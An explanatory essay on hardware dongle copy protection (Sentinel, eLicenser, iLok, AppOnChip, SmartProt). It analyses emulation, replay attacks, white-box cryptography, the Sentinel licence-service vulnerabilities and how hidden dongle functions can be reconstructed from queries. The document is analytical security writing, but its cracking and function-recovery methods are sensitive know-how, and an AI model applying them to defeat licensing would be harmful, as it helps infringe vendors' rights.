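SafeNet listed driver emulation and replay among the most popular attacks in 2005. To counter them, it encrypted the traffic between the program and the dongle. The two use elliptic-curve cryptography, a form of public-key cryptography, to agree on a new AES key for each session, so an attacker can't reuse messages recorded in an earlier one.

SafeNet called the result "hack-proof" and said that elliptic-curve cryptography was considered mathematically impossible to hack. Nobody has proved this, but the mathematics was probably not the weak part. The encrypted connection runs between the dongle and Roofcalc, which is on a computer that the attacker controls. An attacker who finds the session key in memory can read the traffic. He can also record Roofcalc's query before the library encrypts it and the answer after the library decrypts it.

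Thales' *White box cryptography* acknowledges the problem with the key, which the earlier implementation had tried to hide in the host software. The replacement, which ESJ's *SafeNet Releases Software Protection Solution with White-box Cryptography* (2012) dates to April of that year, was designed on the assumption that an attacker can trace everything the program does. Ordinary software keeps the key separate from the cipher and holds it in memory while the cipher uses it. White-box cryptography merges the key into the cipher's calculations, so that it never appears in memory as a value someone could copy.

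Whether this works depends on the design. Cryptographers broke the first published white-box ciphers in 2004 and have broken most published designs since. SafeNet kept its version a trade secret, so those results don't show that it was weak, but the secrecy also kept outsiders from testing it. Even a perfect white-box cipher protects only the key, so a copier can still record the 500 timber blocks and their answers inside Roofcalc, before the encryption begins.

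The greater benefit may be that one emulator can no longer work for every program. Thales builds a separate library for each software vendor, with different secrets and a different structure, so a cracker who has worked through Roofcalc's library should have to start again with a program from another company. Emulators used to take little effort per program because one replacement driver could work for a whole family of dongles. Only Thales and the people attacking the libraries know how different they are in practice.

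Thales' *General Protection Guidelines* also recommend that vendors update the protection software and change their methods between releases. A program that detects tampering can disable the dongle until the vendor sends a signed file to re-enable it. Thales says it has had no report of this happening to an innocent customer. The guidelines even suggest that a tampered program might overwrite data files or deliberately give inaccurate results. This would be a bad idea for Roofcalc, where a false alarm could lead to a beam that is too thin to support the snow.

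### What is known about current Sentinel HL dongles

Current Sentinel HL dongles have a smart card chip with AES, elliptic-curve and RSA cryptography, and a separate AES key for each licensed feature. This makes the secret clearly harder for a copier to read out than in HASP4, whose function was weak enough to imitate. Thales goes further and describes the white-box cryptography as "proven to provide the highest level of protection against hardware emulation".

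That claim comes from the company that sells the dongles. The emulator seller quoted by Collberg did not name Sentinel HL, which fits the view that the newer dongles are harder to emulate. This is weak evidence, though, because the seller also claimed to cover every other dongle. The difficulty of finding the keys is stronger evidence. A full emulator of a Sentinel HL needs AES keys that copiers cannot get by guessing or by watching the dongle's answers, so they would have to attack the chip. A table of recorded answers or a copy of the decrypted program requires neither the keys nor an attack on the chip.

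According to Thales' *End-User Keys*, Sentinel HL dongles in what it calls the HASP configuration work with any software that requires the older HASP HL, which is convenient for a vendor with thousands of installed copies. But the new chip can't add an encrypted connection to an old program that wasn't written to use one, so how well a Sentinel HL protects Roofcalc depends on when its vendor last updated the program's calls to the dongle.

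### The licence service on the customer's machine

All this software runs on the customer's computer and can also make that computer vulnerable to attack. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky kept finding hasplms.exe, the service that manages Sentinel licences, on the computers of industrial customers whose defences they were testing. They eventually examined it and found 14 vulnerabilities, as Securelist's *A silver bullet for the attacker* reports.

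The worst flaws let an attacker elsewhere on the network run his own code on the machine. That code ran with SYSTEM privileges, the highest level in Windows, because the service did. The service accepted network connections by default, and some installers also opened the firewall for it. When someone plugged in a Sentinel dongle for the first time, Windows could download and install the driver and service automatically, even with the screen locked. The service then stayed on the machine even if the program that had needed it was removed.

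A remote attacker could also switch on the service's administration page after the customer had switched it off. ICS-CERT's *Gemalto Sentinel License Manager*, a US government advisory, rated this flaw 9.9 out of 10 for severity.

The service had protection, similar to what Sentinel sells to vendors, to keep the computer's owner from reverse engineering it. This made analysis harder, so the researchers fed the service malformed input to see what would fail. The developers had left out the standard safeguards against buffer overflows, an old class of error in which too much input overwrites neighbouring memory, and this left the owner's computer open to attack by strangers.

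The flaws mattered because many companies used the product. Securelist cites a 2011 estimate by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that SafeNet Sentinel had 40% of the licence control market in North America and over 60% in Europe. ABB, General Electric and HP were among the companies whose products used it, and by some estimates there were 40,000 such companies. Kaspersky did not report any real attacks that used the flaws.

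Customers learned of the problem slowly. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *KLCERT-17-002* (2017), the researcher reported one of the flaws on 5 December 2016, Gemalto, which then owned Sentinel, issued a private notice on 16 June 2017, and Kaspersky published its advisory on 28 July. For the last three flaws, Gemalto released a new driver on 21 July without mentioning what it fixed. Gemalto said it had notified all its customers through their accounts, but several software developers who contacted Kaspersky after publication were still shipping vulnerable versions without knowing it.

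The carpenter would have been further down this chain, since he bought Roofcalc rather than Sentinel, and might not have known that the service existed. Kaspersky advised users to install version 7.6 of the driver and, where possible, to block the service's port at the edge of their network. A later advisory, CISA's *Thales DIS SafeNet Sentinel LDK License Manager Runtime*, describes another flaw, in the runtime's Windows versions before 7.101, that let someone who already had access to the machine gain higher privileges.

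An emulator is no safer in this respect, because it is also a driver, and the customer has even less reason to trust its seller. Removing the extra software is a better remedy. Vendors can convert Sentinel HL dongles in the field to a configuration that uses the operating system's built-in drivers, and Thales' *Upgrading Sentinel HL Keys* notes that a converted dongle may no longer need the separate Sentinel software.

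## Steinberg's eLicenser and PACE's iLok in music software

The German company Syncrosoft made a dongle that became common in music software. It tried to give the dongle the unpredictable exchanges that Guardant considers hardest to emulate. Syncrosoft's best-known customer was Steinberg, which makes Cubase, a program for recording and editing music. According to Sonicstate's *Steinberg And Syncrosoft Deal* (2008), Steinberg bought the technology in December 2008, along with Syncrosoft's development team. Steinberg then offered the technology to other companies under the name eLicenser.

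The main alternative was the iLok, from the Californian company PACE Anti-Piracy. According to the recording magazine Sound On Sound, it was probably the dongle that audio developers used most. The magazine listed Waves, whose plug-ins had earlier used HASP, among those developers. Both dongles could hold licences from several companies at once.

### Making results depend on the dongle

Syncrosoft's engineers knew how crackers built emulators. A 2004 Syncrosoft patent application, *Method for processing data* (Harder, Peeters and colleagues), describes vendors who add random decoy queries to make a table of recorded answers too large. The attacker records everything and keeps only the queries that occur more than once, because the program probably uses only those answers. His emulator returns random numbers for the other queries, in case the program checks that the answers vary.

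Harder and Peeters had patented a better defence in 1990. The dongle and the program calculate the same secret function. The program uses its own result to introduce an error into its work, then uses the dongle's result to correct the error just before it would do harm. For example, Roofcalc might add 37 to the span of the roof and later subtract whatever number the dongle returns. With the dongle attached, that number is 37 and Roofcalc calculates the correct beam. If a cracker removes the call to the dongle, Roofcalc calculates a beam for a much wider roof.

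This method has no comparison for an attacker to patch, but the program also contains the secret function. The vendor therefore has to split the function into pieces and hide them in different places, which Harder and colleagues call very laborious.

Syncrosoft also made a USB device that ran parts of a program on a smart card chip. *A short introduction to Syncrosoft*, on the Finnish forum hopeinenomena.fi, seems to refer to this kind of design, with part of the application's code encrypted on the key. Another patent, *Device for protecting against unauthorized use of software*, covers a system in which the host sends program code to a separate processor and fails if the results are missing or wrong. Patent Leaderboard's *Wulf Harder* lists it as granted to Harder and Peeters in 2011. But Harder and colleagues considered such devices too slow to run the essential parts of many applications.

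### Calculating with encoded numbers

The 2004 application therefore leaves most of the work on the host and disguises the numbers. Suppose Roofcalc has to add a snow load of 2 and a roof weight of 1. The protected version stores both in encoded form, as a′ and b′, and calculates an encoded sum:

c′ = E₃( E₁⁻¹(a′) + E₂⁻¹(b′) )

E₁, E₂ and E₃ are different secret encodings, and E₁⁻¹ and E₂⁻¹ undo the first two. The vendor merges these steps in advance into a single operation that computes c′ directly from a′ and b′, because if the host carried them out separately, its owner could read the plain numbers between them.

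In a toy version with single digits, E₁ might add 3, E₂ add 5 and E₃ multiply by 7, each keeping only the last digit. The load of 2 becomes 5 and the weight of 1 becomes 6. For that pair, the merged table contains 1, which is the code for their original sum, 3. The host looks up this entry without producing the plain sum.

A cracker would soon work out encodings this simple. In the real design, each operation is a small machine that reads a number one symbol at a time, and its output also depends on a state left by the earlier symbols, much as a person adding by hand carries a digit. Merging several machines takes no extra steps when the program runs, but it can take a lot of memory, because the number of states can reach the product of the numbers in the parts. Two decoders and an encoder with 50 states each, merged with a two-state adder, could need

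50 × 50 × 50 × 2 = 250,000 states

The dongle supplies only one of the encodings, E₁. Roofcalc sends the snow load to the dongle, which applies E₁ and returns a′. The merged addition on the host then undoes E₁, and everything after it also runs on the host. If the dongle's answer is missing or wrong, the sum is wrong.

This avoids the dilemma that HASP and Sentinel vendors faced, because the snow load depends on the altitude the carpenter enters, and Roofcalc still needs the result.

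The application also addresses dongle sharing. The protected function can keep a hidden value that changes with each calculation and affects the next result, so two copies of Roofcalc using one dongle would interfere with each other's results. A free trial version can leave out the dongle, but Harder and colleagues warn that it must have reduced functions, because otherwise a cracker could move its unprotected operations into the full version.

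The host has to undo the dongle's encoding, so the owner's computer contains, in disguised form, what he needs to write an emulator. The protection depends on how hard it is to take the merged operation apart. Harder and colleagues say this is a hard problem in many cases, but they describe no trial attack on a protected program. White-box cryptography relies on the same kind of disguise, and Harder's later patents are listed under the company Whitecryption.

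Syncrosoft sold a technology called MCFACT, which Steinberg kept after the purchase. MCFACT was probably this method or a version of it, although the application doesn't use the name. The application also doesn't show how much of Cubase used the method.

### How long Cubase held out

The evidence on cracks is much weaker than the evidence on the design, consisting mostly of users' remarks. Cubase SX 3 came out in 2004, according to Sound On Sound. In February 2007, a member of a Linux audio mailing list wrote that cracking groups such as H2O and Radium no longer bothered with challenging programs like the recent versions of Cubase (quoted in Lee, 2007). This was an outsider's opinion, and he thought the groups had little incentive beyond boredom. If he was right, Cubase may have been safe partly because cracking it was too much work for people who weren't being paid.

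Users on Steinberg's forum later disagreed about whether anyone had cracked the company's software. In the discussion *Version of Cubase that does not use the dongle*, one user had thought that nobody had ever cracked Cubase 4 or 5, but conceded that this now appeared to be wrong. Another insisted that outsiders had never compromised Steinberg's programs. Neither said whether a crack imitated the dongle or removed the calls to it, or how long it took to make.

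These remarks suggest that the protection held for longer than a few months, since users had come to regard two versions as uncracked, but we can't infer a more exact figure from them. We also can't tell from them whether it held because of the encoded calculations, the many dongle calls, or the crackers' loss of interest.

A crack for one product would not necessarily work on others with the same dongle. A vendor can generate the encodings at random for each program, so someone who untangled Cubase's calculations would have to start again with another company's synthesiser. But companies using the eLicenser shared the dongle and the tools for connecting a program to it, so a mistake in those tools would affect every product built with them until each company released a corrected version.

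### Three generations of iLok

PACE's early design was closer to an envelope. *System and method for preventing unauthorized use of protected software* (Cronce and Fontana, 2005), a patent assigned to PACE, describes encrypting the program and using an external security device to control its use. This design has the usual weakness of an envelope unless the developer also makes the program depend on the dongle while it runs.

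PACE said in 2016 that nobody had compromised the iLok hardware in the 16 years since its release, according to Production Expert's *iLok 3 Announced* (2016). A user on Steinberg's forum said that crackers had readily broken iLok protection. Both statements may be true, because PACE was talking about the device, and a cracker who patches a plug-in or saves a decrypted copy of it doesn't need to compromise the device.

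For the same reason, the third iLok, announced that year, offers limited protection. PACE said that the way it packed the components into the metal case made the device virtually impossible to duplicate. This protects against counterfeit iLoks, but not against programs patched to run without an iLok.

The other changes between generations mostly concerned convenience. The original iLok held up to 118 licences, the second 500 and the third 1,500, according to Pro Tools Expert's *ilok help*. The second arrived in 2011. That year, according to Thornton's *iLok Dongle* (2011), all current versions of the recording program Pro Tools required an iLok for the first time. Pro Tools 11 and later versions did not work with the original model, so some owners had to buy a new dongle to upgrade. None of this shows whether protected programs took longer to crack with each generation.

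### What paying users put up with

Every call to a dongle takes time, and Cubase users noticed the delay. On Steinberg's forum, one user complained that SX 2, SX 3 and early versions of Cubase 4 made so many calls during audio operations that the program became unresponsive, especially with complex projects. Another remembered waiting three or four seconds after clicking a button marked "e". He said recordings of the traffic had proved the dongle was responsible, but Steinberg spoke only of "dongle optimisation".

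At an assumed 20 milliseconds per call, a three-second delay would require 150 calls. The forum users gave no such measurements, but Sound On Sound independently noted that a newer, shorter Syncrosoft dongle might make some applications more responsive than the pre-2004 model did, which supports the complaint that the dongle was slowing programs down. Dongle calls are harder to remove when they are built into a program's ordinary work, but the customer then has to wait for them.

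A broken dongle could stop a musician's work. In 2009, Sound On Sound published the account of a musician whose Syncrosoft dongle had failed. He needed plug-ins from three companies for one track. Steinberg would issue new codes only after it received the broken dongle, and he missed his deadline. Losing a dongle was worse. Sound On Sound warned in its advice on dongles that owners often had to buy the software again, even if they had registered it.

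The companies were strict about lost dongles because a vendor that sends a replacement can't tell whether two people are now using one licence. But the same strictness leaves an honest customer without the program he paid for. Putting several companies' licences on one dongle saves USB ports, but it also means that a single fault can disable all of those products.

iLok users had other problems. Some iLoks did not work properly in USB 3 ports, and Production Expert (2013) recommended connecting them through a hub or, in a later update, buying an iLok 3. When PACE introduced its iLok License Manager, Attack Magazine reported that synchronising could remove users' authorisations, seemingly at random. Sound On Sound described how PACE's staff fixed most of one group of cases by the next day. But CDM's *iLok Issues Plague Pro Tools, Plug-in Users for Weeks*, as its title indicates, reported much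 longer trouble, and pointed out that developers had lost the argument for buying software if the cracked version was more reliable.

Users can lose access to their software even when the licence is online. Production Expert also reported that congestion on Google's network disrupted iLok Cloud, PACE's alternative to a physical iLok, and that users could not run Pro Tools during the disruption.

### Steinberg gives up the dongle

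Steinberg eventually promised a "dongle-free" future. The reasons Sound On Sound quoted were that "an authorisation system shouldn't get in your way" and that protection should not restrict people who had bought the software. Steinberg did not present the change as a response to cracks.

Steinberg began replacing the eLicenser with Steinberg Licensing in January 2022. Walden (2022) reported in *Steinberg Cubase Pro 12* that Cubase 12 no longer needed the dongle. Steinberg finished moving its products to the new system in November 2023. Steinberg Licensing let customers use one licence on up to three computers, according to Steinberg's *eLicenser Service Ends in 2025*.

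The change was also difficult for Steinberg because its programs were closely tied to the dongle. In the interview *Steinberg License System Change*, the company explained that a customer might upgrade to Cubase 12, which had no eLicenser code, but still use plug-ins that needed the eLicenser and were hard to rebuild. A vendor who builds a dongle into a program's calculations therefore has to keep supporting the dongle for as long as customers use the program, or rebuild the program without it.

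Steinberg shut down the eLicenser service on 20 May 2025. Older programs still run if their licences are on a working dongle, but users can no longer activate licences or transfer them to another dongle. If the dongle breaks or goes missing, Steinberg cannot replace the licences on it.

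## Dongles that run part of the program

Syncrosoft disguised most of the computation but left it on the host. A code-executing dongle moves part of the computation onto a chip that the owner can't easily read. Researchers had worked out most of this design by the end of the 1980s, when few chips were large enough for it to be of much use.

### A smart card that needed its reader

In *A Method of Software Protection Based on the Use of Smart Cards*, Schaumueller-Bichl and Piller (1985) describe a system they had presented at a cryptography conference the year before. It used the CP8, a smart card from the French company Bull. Customers could copy a protected program freely but could run it only with the right card in a reader attached to the computer.

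At intervals, the program sent the card a pseudo-random number to encipher, enciphered the same number itself and compared the results. It also depended on the card for data, such as the starting values of important variables. The vendor could put the most valuable parts of the program on the card in enciphered form and have them run outside the host.

A cracker can patch the comparison and record the stored data, which never change. Schaumueller-Bichl and Piller required the data to stay fixed, because a vendor who changed them in a new release would have to send every customer a new card.

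Running code outside the host was the more durable idea, but the cards of 1984 could not run a vendor's own programs, so the card reader ran them instead. The deciphered code was therefore in a reader on the customer's desk, and the paper describes no protection against someone opening it. Schaumueller-Bichl and Piller expected the card to run the code itself once freely programmable cards became available.

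They claimed buying a licence, or even writing an equivalent program, would be considerably easier and cheaper than copying a protected one. They reported no attempt to break the system. Cost was the more immediate obstacle, because hardly anyone owned a card reader and the vendor had to supply one. They estimated the system would pay for itself only with programs priced at $3,000 to $5,000 or more.

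### IBM's secure coprocessor

ABYSS, short for "a basic Yorktown security system", came from IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York. White and Comerford (1990), in *ABYSS*, present it as an architecture for protecting software on small computers and larger ones. They and a colleague had applied for a patent on a design of this kind in November 1986.

The patent *Software protection system using a single-key cryptosystem* (Chandra, Comerford and White, 1989) divides a program into a plain part, which runs on the host, and an encrypted part, which runs on a physically secure coprocessor attached to the host. The vendor encrypts the second part with its own key. A coprocessor then encrypts that key under a supervisor key, which the hardware maker has stored in all its coprocessors. The customer receives the encrypted code and the encrypted key together.

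As described so far, any coprocessor could run any program, so the vendor also supplies a cartridge that authorises one coprocessor and then becomes useless. The cartridge contains two rows of secret bits. The coprocessor sends it a random query. For each bit of the query, the cartridge returns the corresponding bit from one row and erases that bit in both rows. The coprocessor can check the reply because it has an encrypted copy of both rows.

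A pirate who records this exchange learns half of the secret bits. If he builds a false cartridge for a second coprocessor, he will face a new random query. At each position he has an even chance of knowing the bit he needs, and otherwise he has to guess. His chance of getting one bit right is

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾

and his chance of getting all n bits right is (¾)ⁿ. For a query of 128 bits, a length assumed here, that is about 1 in 10¹⁶. The cartridge can therefore use an exposed cable without giving the pirate a recording worth replaying.

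The supervisor keys are a greater risk than the cartridges. Chandra and colleagues point out that someone who broke open a cartridge could redistribute only the one program that came with it, while someone who read the supervisor keys out of a coprocessor could unlock the vendors' keys for every program written for that maker's hardware.

A related IBM patent, *Implementing privilege on microprocessor systems for use in software asset protection*, offers a partial defence against the false sections that Maña and colleagues warned about. A false section might still run, but it couldn't access the keys. The design uses one processor to run the vendor's code and another to handle the keys. The first can't access the second's memory or communicate with the host, and the second clears the first's memory before loading new code.

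IBM also had to decide how much hardware to protect. *The TrustNo 1 Cryptoprocessor Concept* notes that only very tiny applications fit into a single chip, as in a smart card, and that few people can use a computer in a locked room. IBM's µABYSS project took a middle course and protected a whole circuit board. This gave the protected code more space, but the customer needed more elaborate equipment than a card.

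### SmartProt, from card to running program

SmartProt, which Maña and Pimentel described in *An Efficient Software Protection Scheme* (2001), again used a smart card. Its final version encrypts the protected sections with a symmetric key and uses the public key of the customer's card only to deliver that key. They first considered encrypting each section with the card's public key, but the card would have decrypted much more slowly, the vendor would have had to prepare a separate copy for each customer, and anyone who knew the public key could have encrypted a false section.

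Maña and colleagues divide the later, fuller design into four phases. In the first, card setup, the card generates a key pair and sends its manufacturer the public key and a secret identifier that shows the card is genuine. The manufacturer returns a certificate for the public key.

The vendor carries out the production phase once for each release. A tool selects sections of the program, translates them into code for the card, and works out which intermediate values can stay on the card between calls. It obfuscates the rest of the program and adds fake code, so that the code around a missing section reveals less about what that section did. Then it encrypts the sections under a random key and replaces each one with a call that sends the encrypted section to the card.

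The customer buys a licence in the authorization phase. His card sends the vendor its certificate and a random number. The vendor checks the certificate and replies with the key to the sections, the conditions of use, a serial number and the same random number, all encrypted for that card. Without the certificate check, a pirate could generate a key pair on his own computer, claim it belonged to a card, and read the section key out of the licence.

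The card decrypts each program section it receives, translates it into its internal format, runs it and returns some of the results. It keeps other results for later calls, so two computers sharing one card reader would disturb each other's calculations and both get wrong answers. The sections also take in and return dummy values that don't affect the real result, which makes the real function harder to work out.

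SmartProt would have spared Cubase users some of their trouble with broken dongles, because it lets the owner prepare a spare card. The main card transfers its licence to the spare, effective on a set future date. The owner keeps postponing that date while the main card works. If the main card fails, the spare takes over when the date arrives.

### One function's path through AppOnChip

AppOnChip works much like SmartProt, but it is a commercial product for ordinary Windows programs. Suppose Roofcalc's vendor uses it to protect the function that calculates the snow load.

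He starts with the finished program and a map file, the compiler's list of the program's functions and their locations. AppOnChip uses the list to find code the dongle could run and suggests which functions to protect. Thales' *Protecting With AppOnChip (NG Engine)* describes the tool as moving functions or segments of them. Thales' more recent *Enhancing Protection With "AppOnChip"* refers to fragments, so part of the snow-load function may stay on the host even after the vendor has ticked its name in the table.

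The vendor can first produce a test version of Roofcalc and use it as a carpenter would. According to Thales' *AppOnChip (.NET)*, this version records how often each suitable fragment runs, and the vendor can then drop functions that would slow the program too much.

When the vendor builds the version for sale, the tool cuts the snow-load code out of Roofcalc and leaves a placeholder. It encrypts and signs the code with a key specific to the vendor, then stores the encrypted code elsewhere in the program. The vendor doesn't have to change his source code as long as he uses a compiler whose map files the tool can read.

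On the carpenter's computer, Roofcalc reaches the placeholder and uploads the encrypted code to the Sentinel HL dongle. The dongle decrypts the code and runs it in a virtual machine, which is software that imitates a processor. The code takes the altitude and span as input and returns the snow load to Roofcalc, which then continues. If the carpenter enters another altitude, the dongle can run the code again immediately because it is still loaded. But the dongle has room for only one function, so when Roofcalc calls a different protected function, the new code replaces the old.

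Thales says that this process never exposes protected functions in a way that would let a cracker analyse them. Elsewhere, Thales says that AppOnChip limits reverse engineering to "black box analysis only", meaning that the attacker can study only inputs and outputs. The second statement is more accurate, because a simple function can reveal itself completely through its outputs. Maña and colleagues give the example

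f(x) = ax + b

where two calls with different values of x are enough to find a and b.

Thales says that AppOnChip can run the code on any dongle with the batch code the vendor used when protecting the program, even if that dongle does not contain the customer's licence. If so, every dongle in the batch must be able to decrypt the same functions, and a copier who extracted the key from one could read the protected code in every copy of Roofcalc. SmartProt has the same weakness within each release, because all customers' licences contain the same section key.

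### Dongles that store the code permanently

Other makers load the vendor's code into the dongle before the customer receives it. The Chinese company Feitian sells one such dongle, the ROCKEY6 Smart, and Guardant sells another, Guardant Code.

FEITIAN (2010) announced a Plus version of its dongle with 64 KB of memory. The previous model had about 40 KB left after the vendor loaded its RSA and floating-point functions. The dongle has a 32-bit smart card chip, but the vendor's code runs in a C51 virtual machine. C51 is a version of C for the 8051, a small 8-bit microcontroller from 1980, so vendors write for a much simpler machine than the actual chip.

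Guardant Code gives the vendor more space. Guardant lists 128 or 352 KB of flash memory for code and constants, depending on the model, and 20 KB of working memory. According to another Guardant page, the dongle's processor has a Cortex-M3 core, a general-purpose design from Arm. Chip makers use this core in many different products, so the core alone doesn't show how well the chip resists attempts to read its memory.

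| Dongle | Where the code is when not in use | Space for the code | What runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartProt | Encrypted on the host | One section at a time | Virtual machine on a smart card |
| AppOnChip | Encrypted on the host, with the last function used also in the dongle | One function at a time | Virtual machine in the dongle |
| ROCKEY6 Smart Plus | In the dongle | 64 KB of user memory | C51 virtual machine |
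| Guardant Code | In the dongle | 128 or 352 KB of flash | Cortex-M3 processor |

Storing the code permanently saves the time needed to upload it, and the copier can't get even an encrypted version from the program's files. But if the vendor finds a mistake in the snow-load function, he has to update every dongle as well as Roofcalc with the other two products, while with AppOnChip he only has to send customers a new version of Roofcalc. With permanent storage, all his protected functions also have to fit into the dongle together, whereas AppOnChip and SmartProt can use any number of functions as long as each one fits.

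Working memory is often the tighter limit. Guardant Code's 20 KB could hold at most 5,120 four-byte numbers, enough for a square table with 71 rows and 71 columns. The real capacity is smaller because the program's stack, input and output share that space. A formula for snow load needs almost none of it, but an analysis of a large roof frame, with hundreds of equations to solve together, could easily need more than 20 KB.

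### What each call costs

Suppose that one call to the dongle takes 10 milliseconds. This is an assumed figure, but it makes the arithmetic easy. The share of Roofcalc's running time that goes to waiting for the dongle is

calls per second × seconds per call

At 20 calls a second, this is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, or a fifth of the running time. Most carpenters would probably accept that. At 1,000 calls a second, the result is 10, so the dongle would need ten seconds to do one second's work. The dongle could handle at most 100 calls a second, which would leave no time for the rest of Roofcalc.

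A modern processor can execute a short function millions of times a second, so many of a program's core functions run too often to be moved into a dongle. Thales' *Protecting With AppOnChip* warns vendors about functions inside loops and about recursive functions, which call themselves.

Uploading code makes the timing worse. Suppose that each upload takes another 50 milliseconds and that Roofcalc has two protected functions, one for the snow load and one for the thickness of a rafter. To calculate 100 rafters, it might call the two functions alternately. Each call then replaces the code that the next call needs, and the job takes

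200 × (10 + 50) ms = 12 seconds

If Roofcalc calculated all the snow loads first and then all the thicknesses, it would need only two uploads:

200 × 10 ms + 2 × 50 ms = 2.1 seconds

The functions and the number of calls are the same in both cases. For good performance, a vendor may therefore have to reorganise the program, even though the tool can protect it without changes to the source code. A network dongle causes more trouble because ten users might all be calling different functions, and each user's calls would repeatedly displace code from the dongle that the others were about to use.

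Maña and colleagues considered communication the main bottleneck. By their figures, the older smart card interface carried 9.8 kilobits a second and newer USB cards carried 256. A 6 KB section would take nearly five seconds to send over the older interface and about 0.2 seconds over USB.

The breakdown was different in Kreickamas's experiment, where protection made a program four times slower. Running the protected module took 59% of the protected program's roughly 400 milliseconds, exchanging messages took 15%, decrypting the licence took 14%, and decrypting the 6 KB module took only about 2%.

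But Kreickamas simulated the smart card in software on a laptop, whose processor he estimated to be about 40 to 50 times faster than a real card's. The module, which solved a differential equation in 1,000 steps, took roughly 240 milliseconds in his simulation. If the speed difference carried over directly, a real card would need 10 to 12 seconds. His factor of four is much too optimistic for this kind of calculation.

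### How the protection fails with the chip intact

Thales is frank about the ways in which a vendor can waste AppOnChip, and none of them involves an attack on the chip.

The vendor might protect a secondary function, such as the one that checks the licence or contacts the company's server. The code is safe inside the dongle, but a cracker doesn't need it. He can disable the call to it, and Roofcalc will still work. This protection has the same weakness as the presence check in the Kaunas experiment, although the dongle costs more.

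An attacker can replay the output of a function that always receives the same data, such as one that calculates the timber table from fixed values, however complicated the calculation is.

Moving a function into the dongle also does little to protect it if an earlier version of the program ran it on the host. If Roofcalc 3 calculated the snow load on the host, a copier can use that code to replace the dongle's calculation in Roofcalc 4. This is a serious limitation for an established program, because most of its valuable code is already on customers' computers. The vendor can still protect features added in version 4, but these may be the ones customers would miss least.

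The same problem can arise within one release. AppOnChip doesn't work with Sentinel SL, Thales' software-only licences, so a vendor who wants to offer both AppOnChip and software-only licences has to make a second build of Roofcalc without AppOnChip. A copier who can remove the envelope from that build would find the snow-load function in it.

The snow load is also a poor choice because building standards publish the formulas for it. A copier could look up the formula and write the function himself in an afternoon, without an old version of Roofcalc or a record of the dongle's answers. FEITIAN is right that a copied program is incomplete without its dongle, but somebody may be able to write the missing functions. The company's claim that moving functions into a dongle "can provide absolute protection" therefore can't be true of functions in general.

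### Choosing a function worth moving

Thales' warnings give a fairly good description of the kind of function to put in the dongle. Roofcalc must be useless without it, and the function's input must come from the carpenter's own work. The vendor must never have released it in readable form. It should also be long, because according to Thales, crackers find the logic of larger blocks harder to guess, and Roofcalc should call it at most a few times a second.

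Guardant puts most weight on the input, because data that the program processes anyway varies without any effort from the developer.

A better candidate in Roofcalc might be the function that plans the cuts. It takes the lengths of the rafters and the timber the carpenter has in stock, and decides which piece to cut from which beam to waste the least wood. The carpenter runs it once or twice for each roof, so even a two-second wait would hardly bother him. It has dozens of inputs that differ for every building, and the rules it follows may be the company's own. A cracker who disabled it would have a program that couldn't produce a cutting list.

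Even this function may be a poor fit, because finding a good set of cuts can take a lot of computing, and a dongle may be too slow or have too little memory for a large roof. The vendor could leave the search on the host and move only the rules for judging a plan to the dongle, but the search would then call those rules thousands of times. The vendor would need an intermediate step that is complicated enough to be worth hiding and runs rarely enough not to slow the program too much. Some programs may not have one. An audio filter, for example, consists entirely of fairly simple arithmetic repeated tens of thousands of times a second.

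Vendors can't leave this choice entirely to the tool. AppOnChip's automatic selection looks for the greatest gain in security with the least loss of speed, and it can measure how long a function is and how often it runs. But it has no obvious way to detect that a formula appears in a building standard or that last year's release contained the same code. A vendor who accepts the suggestions without reviewing them could easily end up with functions that barely slow the program but are easy to replace.

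Thales also recommends protecting many functions, partly because some of them are then more likely to be good choices. Maña and colleagues add that someone copying the program has to work out every protected section before the copy is complete. But twenty functions that each take an hour to guess add up to only 20 hours of work, and one difficult function could take far longer.

### The thin record of breaks

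There seems to be no well-documented public break of AppOnChip, but this is weak evidence of its strength, because crackers often release a working copy without explaining how they made it. ROCKEY6 and Guardant Code come from China and Russia respectively, so much of the information about attacks on them is probably in Chinese or Russian and hard for outsiders to find. Maña and colleagues base their case for SmartProt on its design and report no attempt to crack a protected program.

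A cracked copy of a protected program wouldn't show whether the chip is secure either, because it could have two causes. If someone had read the keys out of the chip, they could decrypt every function that relied on those keys, however complicated, and the vendor would need new keys or new hardware to protect the next release. If the vendor had moved only a snow-load formula into the dongle, an attacker could have reproduced it without reading the chip, and the vendor could fix the problem by moving a function that is harder to reproduce.

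A better chip would not have helped Válbasas's prototype either, because its hidden function was too simple.

Thales says cloning a dongle is extremely costly, because the copier needs special tools and expertise and then has to manufacture the duplicates. Each Sentinel HL also encrypts its memory differently, so copying the contents into another one doesn't work. These are good defences against counterfeit dongles, but a copier who works out the protected functions can distribute them as ordinary code in a patched Roofcalc, with nothing to manufacture and no cost per copy.

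## Recovering hidden code from its inputs and outputs

A copier who cannot open the chip can still plug in a dongle that he bought legally, send values to the hidden function, and record the answers. He then looks for a replacement function that gives the same answers, including for inputs he has never tried. He can choose which inputs to send, while someone who records ordinary traffic sees only the inputs that Roofcalc happens to send. The number of queries the copier needs depends mostly on the kind of function the vendor hid.

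### Counting the queries

Suppose he suspects a linear function of three variables with a constant:

f(x, y, z) = ax + by + cz + d

He sends (0, 0, 0) and gets 40, which is d. Then he sends (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and gets 43, 52 and 41. Subtracting 40 from each gives a = 3, b = 12 and c = 1, so he has the whole function after four queries. He can check it with a fifth query, (10, 5, 2), which should return 132. If the function rejects a span of zero, he can use any four points that don't lie in one plane.

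A cubic polynomial in three variables has 20 coefficients: one constant, 3 for the single variables, 6 for squares and products of two, and 10 for the terms of third degree. Each query still gives one linear equation in the unknown coefficients, so 20 well-chosen queries are enough. In general, a polynomial of degree d in n variables has

(n + d)! / (n! × d!)

coefficients, which is only 286 for a cubic in ten variables. A copier who doesn't know the degree can start with one and raise it until his predictions match new answers.

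If the dongle rounds its results to whole millimetres, the copier may need many more queries to find the exact coefficients. But Roofcalc only prints whole millimetres, so a close approximation is good enough for the carpenter. Attackers can likewise train an approximate substitute for the hidden part of a neural network.

If the function has no pattern, the copier can still build a complete table if the input is short. The times below use the 10 milliseconds per call assumed earlier.

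| Hidden function | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, three variables and a constant | 4 | 0.04 seconds |
| Cubic polynomial, three variables | 20 | 0.2 seconds |
| Any function of two bytes | 65,536 | 11 minutes |
| Any function of three bytes | 16,777,216 | 47 hours |
| Any function of four bytes | 4,294,967,296 | 500 days |
| AES with a fixed key, complete table | 2¹²⁸ | about 10²⁹ years |

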